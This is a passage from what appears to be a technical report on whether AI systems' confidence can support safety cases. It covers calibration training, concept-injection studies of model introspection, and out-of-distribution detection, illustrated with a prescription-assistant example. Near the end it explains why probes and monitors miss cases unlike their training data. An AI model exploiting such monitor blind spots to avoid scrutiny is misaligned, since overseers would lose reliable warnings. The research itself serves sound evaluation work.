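| Llama-8B | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC reduced calibration error in all three models, but none of them became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than before any training. A model that became less confident about everything could show the same pattern. On math, by contrast, RL-ARC raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.83. Most of what this model learned about spotting its own errors therefore applied only to math, the kind of question it had practised on.

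The results for Qwen2.5-7B also conflict somewhat with those of Damani and colleagues, who found an AUROC of 0.60 on unfamiliar datasets after math training with the same reward. The two teams used different test sets, which may heavily affect how much discrimination appears to transfer. A developer would need to measure transfer on questions from the intended use.

### Larger models, longer tasks and later training

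The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Frontier models may have less to gain from the same training. ESMA raised type-2 $d'$ only from 0.90 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5 14B, which was already good at judging its knowledge, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 start from about the same level. But Qwen2.5 14B's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77, so a high starting point doesn't rule out improvement.

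All these methods reward a single answer that software can check immediately. An agent that works for hours produces only one outcome at the end, so training its confidence this way would require many long and expensive runs. The agent would also have to revise its estimate as it worked, and Barkan and colleagues found that models do this badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* leaves to future work the problem of judging what an agent can accomplish, as opposed to what it knows.

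Another limitation is that these experiments measured self-knowledge straight after calibration training, while developers keep training their models. If a later round rewarded only correctness, the reward would not depend on the model's stated confidence, so it would do nothing to preserve honest reports. Such training made confidence less informative in models that had never had calibration training. In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the 30-billion-parameter model's AUROC on GPQA from 0.63 to 0.50. Later training can also erase what a model has just learned. When the ESMA researchers applied two standard reinforcement learning methods to the model that had learned the invented facts, its accuracy on those facts fell almost to zero. Until someone tests how long calibration training lasts, a developer who relies on it should measure the model again after the final round of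 training.

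## Can a model report on its own internal states?

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but a good test score doesn't show what that confidence depends on. It might depend on the model's internal state, such as how strongly it recalls a fact, or on surface cues that anyone could see in the question, such as a rare drug name or a long medical history. Both could work equally well in a trial but perform differently when the cases change. A prescription assistant that has learned to be less confident when the medical history is long could miss a dangerous interaction described in two plain sentences. An assistant whose confidence followed its own recall would be more likely to notice it.

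A model's report counts as introspection only if it depends on the internal state itself, and a report based on a surface cue can easily be mistaken for introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Researchers had reported that a model could correctly state its own temperature after writing a sentence. When others asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Its report followed the style of its text, which any reader could have judged.

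Some experimental evidence supports the claim that internal access carries over better to new situations. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report a single number from their own processing, such as the activation of one neuron at a given word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the team overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not reflect the change, because the models had learned to predict the value from other signals that normally accompany it.

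Tang and colleagues then included overwritten values in the training, and the reports began to follow the neuron's value. This also made reports of natural values more accurate, and they improved more on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, than on English Wikipedia. The main experiments used models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. A neuron's value is also much simpler than the chance that an answer is wrong.

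### Early tests of self-prediction

One early approach was to test whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be. They trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behavior. Models predicted their own behavior better than the other models did, which the team took as evidence of introspection. The ability didn't extend to long outputs such as stories, or help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

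Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that the outsiders may have done worse simply because they were different models. Their own test therefore compared each model with close relatives, including versions that differed only in their random starting point. They used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of which only one was grammatical. A model's internal preference between them is

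$$\Delta=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Song and colleagues also asked the model in words which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should follow its own $\Delta$ more closely than they follow the $\Delta$ of a near-identical model.

Across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities about as well as the similarity between the two would predict, and they matched its own probabilities no better than that similarity would predict. A second experiment on word prediction gave the same result. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them. The result is relevant to confidence because sentence probability is closely related to token probability, one of the estimators that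 systems use to decide when to decline. However, these models had not been trained to report such quantities.

In other tests, models had to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that the labels no longer corresponded to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy dropped almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

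Some results are more favorable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would respond, although performance does not readily carry over between tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

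### Concept injection

In most of these tests, the researchers had to infer the model's internal state. Concept injection avoids this because the researchers put the state there themselves. Lindsey (2026) applied it to Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Anthropic first published the work in 2025.

The experiment starts by finding an activation pattern for a concept. Lindsey asked the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for many other words left a pattern $v$ specific to bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its processing and would do so in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this question and wrote its reply, Lindsey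 changed its activations $h$ at one layer, meaning one stage of its computation, to

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The text of the conversation never mentioned bread, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading it.

Another model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model first writes about bread, for example, and then infers from its own words that something has happened. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

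The control trials make this result more impressive than it sounds. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models never claimed to detect one, although a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with that. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general bias toward agreeing can't explain the result.

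Lindsey nevertheless calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The model also did much worse when nobody explained the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% without, but only two of the replies suggested real awareness of the injected concept. A deployed prescription assistant would be in a similar position, since its instructions would not tell it which kind of internal disturbance to look for.

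Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a self-report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for bread at an earlier point in the conversation, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injection worked best at a different layer than in the detection experiment. Lindsey concludes that introspection probably relies on several separate mechanisms, so success at one kind of self-report is weak evidence of success at another.

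### What the follow-up studies found

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the origin of the ability in open models. Gemma 3 27B detected injected concepts in 39% of trials with no false alarms. Its base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The team then tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B saved at successive stages of training. False alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies marked as better and worse. Training on good replies alone did not have this effect.

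Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. A set of features late in the model's processing pushes it to answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many earlier features, which suppress the late ones and allow the model to answer "yes".

Much of the remaining weakness seems to lie in the reporting, which developers can change. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding one small trained component raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms. They think this component mainly makes the model's reporting more assertive without changing the underlying mechanism. They advise treating such reports as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings, partly because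 they don't know whether better detection of injections means better reports of other internal states.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an opening exchange. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether there had been one, so it had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the team added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's results, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only to 0.8% without one.

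Other conditions in the same study make it doubtful that this result shows an accurate explanation helping the model to introspect. With the document, accuracy was 84% when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as retraining, compared with 70% for the true description. (Accuracy is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%.) When the question was vague, accuracy also reached 84% with meaningless filler text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A detection rate measured with one prompt may therefore do little to predict the rate with another.

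Models are also much better at noticing an injection than at identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Correct names tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply, detection barely changed, but for injections at many layers, the model mentioned the concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

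| Model | Source | Noticed | Noticed and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | not listed | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 39% | not listed | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 40% | not listed | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | Lederman and Mahowald | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layers | Lederman and Mahowald | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |

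The procedures differ too much to rank the models. Lederman and Mahowald, for instance, left incoherent replies out of their percentages, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" instead of grading full replies. Claude Opus 4.1 is more than a year old, so its 20% is not a limit on the models of late 2026.

Even models with no false alarms may be responding to more than what the question asks about. At one setting where Qwen3-235B detected injections well, Lederman and Mahowald asked it under injection whether it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the question about injection, so some specific detection remains, but injection clearly made the model more willing to report strange things.

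To test this more directly, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported these trials as injections too. Even when given a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is irregular.

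The reports could still depend on internal states, since an irregularity detector inside the model needs some internal state as input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and identified components that influence whether a model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. This is good evidence that internal states affect the reports, but it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish one kind of internal irregularity from another.

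### Results from November 2026

Two papers from November 2026 suggest that information about an injection can be easy to find inside a model whether or not the model reports it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed models nine numbered sentences, injected a pattern into one sentence, and asked the models which sentence was altered. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that can serve as a confidence estimator, to find the altered sentence from the model's activations.

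| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the network's weights were still random, the probe found the right sentence 37% of the time. Locating an injection may therefore require much less than a general ability to inspect one's own processing. The finished model's score also fell to 37.7% when the injection came six layers later. Its success without any assistant training need not conflict with the results of Macar and colleagues, because their models had to decide whether an injection had happened at all, while here the prompt told the model that one or more sentences might have been altered and asked it to choose.

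*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found the opposite failure, a state that affects a model without appearing in its reports. The researchers injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behavior. They could decode the pattern at the point where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Yet no method of asking produced more reports than in matched control trials, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's statement that nothing is wrong is therefore poor evidence that its internal state is normal.

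### The signal that a name is familiar

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a mechanism inside a Claude model that is closer to what a safety case needs, because it affects whether the model declines to answer. By default, the model tends to refuse questions about a person or thing, but when it recognizes the name, an internal signal switches this refusal off. The mechanism works without researchers adding anything to the model's activations.

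The signal can be wrong, because a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. Lindsey notes that the mechanism for recognizing a name appears to be separate from those that retrieve information about it. A prescription assistant might recognize a common medicine, and so lose its default caution, without having learned how that medicine interacts with a rarer one. Lindsey also argues that a model could use such a mechanism to answer questions about its knowledge without introspecting on its activations.

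An outside observer can also partly estimate familiarity. Singh and colleagues studied conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt claimed. They gave classifiers only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome" for a false claim that Rome is the French capital. The classifiers predicted how strongly Gemma 3 27B held the learned belief with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model's own predictions. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up simple properties such as how common a name is. A confidence report based on familiarity could work well on ordinary questions and fail on obscure questions about famous subjects. The ESMA researchers had the same worry when they tested their model on invented events, and could not fully rule it out.

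### From noticing an injection to noticing an error

We need three premises to conclude that if a model can detect a concept someone has injected, it can also detect when it is about to give a wrong answer.

The argument requires that models can notice changes in their internal states. The injection experiments support this, although success depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the layer. The argument also requires that being wrong leaves some trace in the model's activations. Probes that separate right answers from wrong ones are good evidence of this, at least for the kinds of questions they were trained on.

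The remaining premise is that the mechanism that detects injections also responds to the traces that errors leave. The injection experiments provide no evidence for this, because they compare a model's reports with what the researchers injected, not with the model's own mistakes. Rubin and colleagues also warn that success at locating injections may not extend to assessing whether a model's answers are reliable.

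There are reasons to doubt the premise. An injection produces activations that the text alone would not have produced, and in Rubin and colleagues' main experiment the added pattern was four times as large as a typical activation. A false memory, however, can come from ordinary processing, with nothing irregular to detect. An irregularity detector could also raise false alarms on strange but easy questions, such as a routine renewal request written as a poem.

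However, some evidence suggests that models detect injected concepts partly through mechanisms they also use for natural states. Models never encounter concept injection in training, so, as Lindsey observes, the mechanism that detects it must have developed for some other purpose, which could include noticing mistakes. Tang and colleagues found considerable overlap between the model components that carry injected values and those that carry natural ones. But the components most important for injected values carried only part of the natural signal, and the models had been trained specifically to report both.

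Even if the premise were true, the benefit at current detection rates would be modest. Suppose an assistant gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and a warning signal catches 20% of the errors with no false alarms. Withholding the two flagged answers leaves eight errors among 98, so selective risk falls from 10% to 8.2%. The signal's AUROC is 0.60, because it ranks a right answer above a wrong one in 20% of pairs and ties in the rest. Several of the confidence scores described earlier have a higher AUROC and require no proof of introspection.

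Researchers could test the missing premise by giving a model ordinary questions with known answers, asking after each one whether it noticed anything unusual, and comparing its replies with its mistakes. A stronger test would switch off the features that Macar and colleagues found to be involved in detecting injections and check whether the AUROC of the model's stated confidence falls. If it did, confidence would depend at least partly on the same mechanism. To base a safety case on introspection, a developer would need a result of this kind for the model it plans to release. Without one, it could still use the model's confidence scores, but only as a measured correlation that may fail on cases unlike those tested.

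## Noticing inputs unlike the training data

A confidence score that works in testing can fail when the inputs change. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures and found that calibration worsened, even for models whose confidence had been accurate on clean pictures. A system could guard against this with *out-of-distribution detection*, which means detecting that an input is unlike its training data, and then declining to answer or asking for help regardless of its confidence score.

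A system should flag only some unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *covariate shift*, which leaves the correct label unchanged, from *semantic shift*, which introduces things the model has no correct label for. A scan from another hospital's machine is covariate shift, and a good system should still read it correctly. Showing an airplane to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is semantic shift, and the system should refuse to label it.

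### How detectors score an input

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, uses them to compute a raw score for each class, and converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Detectors differ mainly in which of these stages they use. The simplest takes the highest class probability,

$$s(x)=\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

and flags the input $x$ if this falls below a threshold. *Energy scores* combine the raw scores before the conversion, which keeps information about their overall size that the probabilities lose. Rudner and Toner point out a basic problem with class probabilities, using the example of software that reads handwritten zip codes. If a bug is splattered across the page, the software still has to divide 100% among the ten digits, because it has no way to express "none of the above".

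Other detectors measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples. A common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

where $z$ is the input's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. A gap counts for more if the training examples hardly differ in that direction. Density models instead learn how probable each possible input is under the training data and flag improbable ones. Ensembles, described earlier, flag inputs on which their models disagree.

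A small example shows how these methods can fail. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by how pointed the outlines in a picture are. On this feature, cats average 2 and dogs −2, both with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped spread. If cats and dogs are equally common, the correct probability that a picture with pointedness $x$ shows a cat is

$$p(\text{cat}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}$$

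The classifier gives a cat of average pointedness a 99.97% probability of being a cat. An airplane with a sharp nose and wings might have a pointedness of 3, and the classifier would give it a higher probability, 99.9994%. An energy score would also rate the airplane as more familiar than the cat, and an ensemble trained on the same pictures would probably learn the same rule and agree.

A distance-based detector could catch the airplane if the features also included shininess. Suppose cats and dogs both average 0 on shininess, with a standard deviation of 1, and the airplane scores 20. Its distance $d$ from the average cat is $1^2+20^2=401$, compared with about 2 for a typical cat. But shininess doesn't help tell cats from dogs, so training doesn't push the classifier to represent it. Without that feature, the airplane's distance is 1, the same as the average for real cats.

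Li and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a real network. They trained it to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. (For a detector, AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input looks less familiar to it than a random familiar one.)

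### Far shifts, near shifts and larger models

The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a shift *near* if the new images differ from the training images only in what they show, and *far* if their style is also obviously different. For a model trained on small grayscale images of handwritten digits, small grayscale images of clothing are near and color photographs are far.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023) compared about 40 methods. Its largest test used a standard classifier for ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. A 2017 baseline, which scores each image by the classifier's highest class probability, had an AUROC of 0.85 on far shifts and 0.76 on near ones. The best detector on the same classifier, published in 2023, reached 0.96 and 0.78, so six years of work improved detection much more on far shifts than on near ones. Part of the gap between near and far comes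 from the test's design, because *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted the ImageNet image sets into the two groups by how hard they were to detect.

No detector did best everywhere. One based on the nearest training examples reached an AUROC of 0.91 on near shifts from a small set of photographs called CIFAR-10, but only 0.71 on ImageNet-1K. The detector that did best on ImageNet-1K reached only 0.75 on CIFAR-10. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also argues that rankings of detectors used without task-specific training do not transfer. Zhang and colleagues also added corrupted or restyled pictures of the familiar classes, which a detector should accept. For most methods, AUROC on near shifts dropped by more than 10 points, which suggests that these methods were flagging harmless changes.

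Changing the underlying model has helped near detection more than changing the detector. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used general-purpose models pretrained on very large datasets, without changing them. They computed a single Mahalanobis distance from the average of all the familiar examples, without using class labels. The table gives AUROC for three sizes of the image model DINOv3 and, in the last row, three sizes of the language model Qwen3, up to 4 billion parameters.

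| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers (far) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of other things (near) | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Photographs of similar things (near) | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| Requests a virtual assistant can handle | Requests outside its services | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |

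The smallest model already detected far shifts almost perfectly, and larger models were much better at detecting near ones. The choice of detector also mattered less for larger models. On the ImageNet photographs, the gap between this simple detector and a more elaborate one shrank from 0.093 to 0.005. These results are good evidence that scale helps, at least on shifts of moderate difficulty.

Results are less encouraging for shifts that are harder to detect. Some photographs in ImageNet's validation set show things that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that is labeled as an electric ray. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 of these photographs. They were mistaken for familiar classes during the original labeling, so they are about as close to the training data as unfamiliar inputs can be.

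Rozumnyi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted, called the miss rate here and FPR@95 in the literature. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight conventional classifiers they tested.

| Unfamiliar images | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
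| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 6% | 0.988 |
| Textures | far | 21% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | near | 17% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | 65% | 0.842 |

Almost two-thirds of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images went undetected at this threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.84. Even these figures are optimistic, because each miss rate comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set, and a developer could not pick that detector without first seeing the unfamiliar images. On some older sets, such as Textures, another bias raises the miss rate. These sets contain a few images that belong to ImageNet classes, and correctly accepting them counts as a miss.

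Better models have clearly reduced the miss rate on the older near sets. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested 12 detectors on a small model called Swin-T, and the best missed 42% of NINCO, compared with 17% for EVA02-L. Progress has been slower on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where ResNet50 (26 million parameters) missed 80%, EVA02-L (305 million) missed 65%, and a version of DINOv3 (6.7 billion) missed 64%. The models were also trained differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. But near-perfect results on far shifts give a developer little reason to expect the same on the nearest ones, even with a much larger model.

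### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities

Li and colleagues argue that this difficulty comes from how the methods work. Detectors based on class probabilities measure whether the model is unsure which known label to apply, while detectors based on distance measure whether the input's features are unusual. Neither is the same as detecting whether the input came from a different source than the training data, so even perfect measurements would leave errors.

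A model can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so a good classifier will split its probability between them. When Li and colleagues compared these ordinary but ambiguous photographs with unfamiliar ones, uncertainty scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models were also often confident about unfamiliar images. Across 14 classifiers, detectors based on class scores missed more than 60% of these images on average. A prescription assistant could similarly be unsure about a familiar kind of patient who is close to the line between renewal and referral, and confident about a patient with a condition absent from its training data.

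Common remedies don't remove the mismatch. Ensembles are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs by training several models and checking where their predictions differ. As developers add more pictures of cats and dogs, the models converge on the same rule, and the differences in their predictions about airplanes can shrink even though airplanes are just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues approximated an ensemble by modeling uncertainty in a classifier's last layer, and found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew.

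Another remedy is to add an "other" class, which requires examples to train on. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes. A related method trains the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers. In their test, this lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A hospital using this method might get more warnings about unknown diseases, but the model might read images from a new scanner less accurately.

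Density models seem more promising because they directly estimate how likely an input is under the training data. However, whether $x$ is more likely to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

and a density model supplies only the denominator. An input can be improbable under the training data and even more improbable under anything else. Li and colleagues deliberately made one density model fit its training data less well, and its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

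To see whether scale closes the gap, the team trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Because the classifier had examples of both, an advantage no real detector has, its remaining errors come from features that don't distinguish the two groups. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, its error (1 minus AUROC) was over 5% on a near shift. The best practical detector did considerably worse, and much of its extra error came from giving weight to irrelevant features. In tests on four smaller models, using the unfamiliar images to choose features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

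Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but it is irreducible only for a given model's features, and it shrank slowly as models grew. This doesn't prove that detection of inputs close to the training data has a ceiling. Their argument does show why improvement is hard to forecast. A larger model helps if it happens to represent the difference that matters and the detector gives that difference enough weight.

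An experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues suggests that the second condition is now often the harder one to meet. They tested eight models that match images with text. The detector compared each image with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and with a list of other names, and flagged the image as unfamiliar if the other names matched too well. With a list drawn from a general dictionary, the average miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 75%. With a list of roughly 20 close relatives of each class, written by a language model, it fell to 59%. With the correct names of the things in the unfamiliar images, it was 14%, and the best model missed 6%.

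These models could therefore detect most of the differences, and the detectors mainly lacked a list of what to look for. A developer can improve such a list without waiting for a larger model, for instance by listing the conditions that doctors most often confuse with the ones a system handles. But the correct names came from the test itself, and nobody has them for inputs that have not arrived yet.

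### When detection can be learned

Better features and longer lists may never make a detector good enough for every shift. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues prove that detection is not *learnable* if the combinations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are unrestricted. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best achievable error rate as the examples accumulate, for every combination under consideration.

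One obstacle is overlap, which occurs when familiar and unfamiliar cases can produce the same input. Suppose that short, routine-looking requests make up 10% of a prescription assistant's familiar cases and 50% of its unfamiliar ones, and that nothing else about these requests tells the two apart. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all cases that are unfamiliar. Accepting these requests causes errors in $0.5\alpha$ of all cases, while flagging them causes errors in $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Flagging causes fewer errors only if $\alpha$ is above one-sixth. The training examples are all familiar, so adding more of them provides no information about $\alpha$ and can't show which rule is better.

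Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that detection must meet to be learnable. For every $\alpha$, the lowest achievable error on the mixture has to equal the weighted sum of the lowest errors on each part:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is a detection rule, $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ is its error on unfamiliar ones. In the example, the right side is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and flagging everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. The left side is above zero, because no single rule avoids both kinds of error.

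Even without the overlap, detection can fail because a finite sample leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be a rare familiar case or something new. Fang and colleagues prove that detection still can't be learned in general if the number of possible inputs is unlimited and the detection rules have limited complexity, as those of ordinary neural networks do.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. For a standard type of neural network and sources that never overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. It is also learnable if there are finitely many possible familiar sources and each has a single rule that is close to the best possible both at accepting its inputs and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input that might appear alongside them. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

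*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more hopeful condition. If every familiar input is at least $\tau$ away from every unfamiliar one, a detector can accept any input closer than $\tau$ to a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the number of training examples grows. If familiar inputs also stay within a bounded range, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

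That number may be impractically large. Dividing each of two measurements into ten ranges gives 100 combinations to cover, but doing the same with 20 measurements gives $10^{20}$. Practical detectors reduce the problem by measuring distance between learned features, so they can detect a gap only if it exists in those features. In the cat and dog example, the gap disappears if the network doesn't represent shininess.

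These impossibility results all concern the worst case. For any detector, some combination of inputs will make it fail, but the results don't show how often such combinations occur. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. In a safety case, good test results are therefore evidence about the shifts that were tested, and extending them to other shifts requires a reason to think those shifts are similar.

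### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

Developers train large language models on a huge share of the public internet and often keep the details secret, so it is hard to tell which inputs are unlike the training data. For open models, *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, estimates how much the test material overlaps in meaning with the training data. For closed models, it treats a drop in performance as the sign that the material is unfamiliar.

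A drop in performance is useful for comparing whole datasets, but it can't identify a single new request as unfamiliar in advance, because someone has to mark the answers first. Performance can also drop on familiar subjects when the questions are harder.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a different reference, such as the system's test cases. Barkley and colleagues did something similar when they compared requests with examples a virtual assistant could handle. Their more elaborate detector took about 5 milliseconds per request with Qwen3-4B and could run before the model started writing, so the request could still be sent elsewhere. For a safety case, distance from the test cases is arguably more relevant than distance from the training data, because the evidence about selective risk comes from testing. A model may have read about a rare disease many times in training, but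 if no test patient had it, the developer hasn't measured how well the system handles it.

Confidence scores are a poor replacement for this kind of check. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older and much smaller language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar material. They then used two other collections of sentence pairs, and detectors based on BART's class scores missed more than 95% of the unfamiliar inputs in the first and more than 92% in the second. The first collection uses the same three labels, so accepting its inputs may be harmless if BART still answers correctly. The second asks whether a sentence answers a question, so none of BART's labels could be correct, and its confidence scores gave almost no sign of this.

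Probes and other monitors have the same weakness, because they too learn from a limited set of examples. Damani and colleagues' error-predicting classifier, for instance, did well on math but little better than chance on unfamiliar subjects. When a monitor raises no alarm, the answer may be sound, or the case may be unlike anything in the monitor's training. A separate detector could help tell these apart. The developer usually knows exactly which examples the monitor learned from, so checking whether a case resembles them is much easier than comparing it with everything the language model was trained on.

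### Narrow domains with written limits

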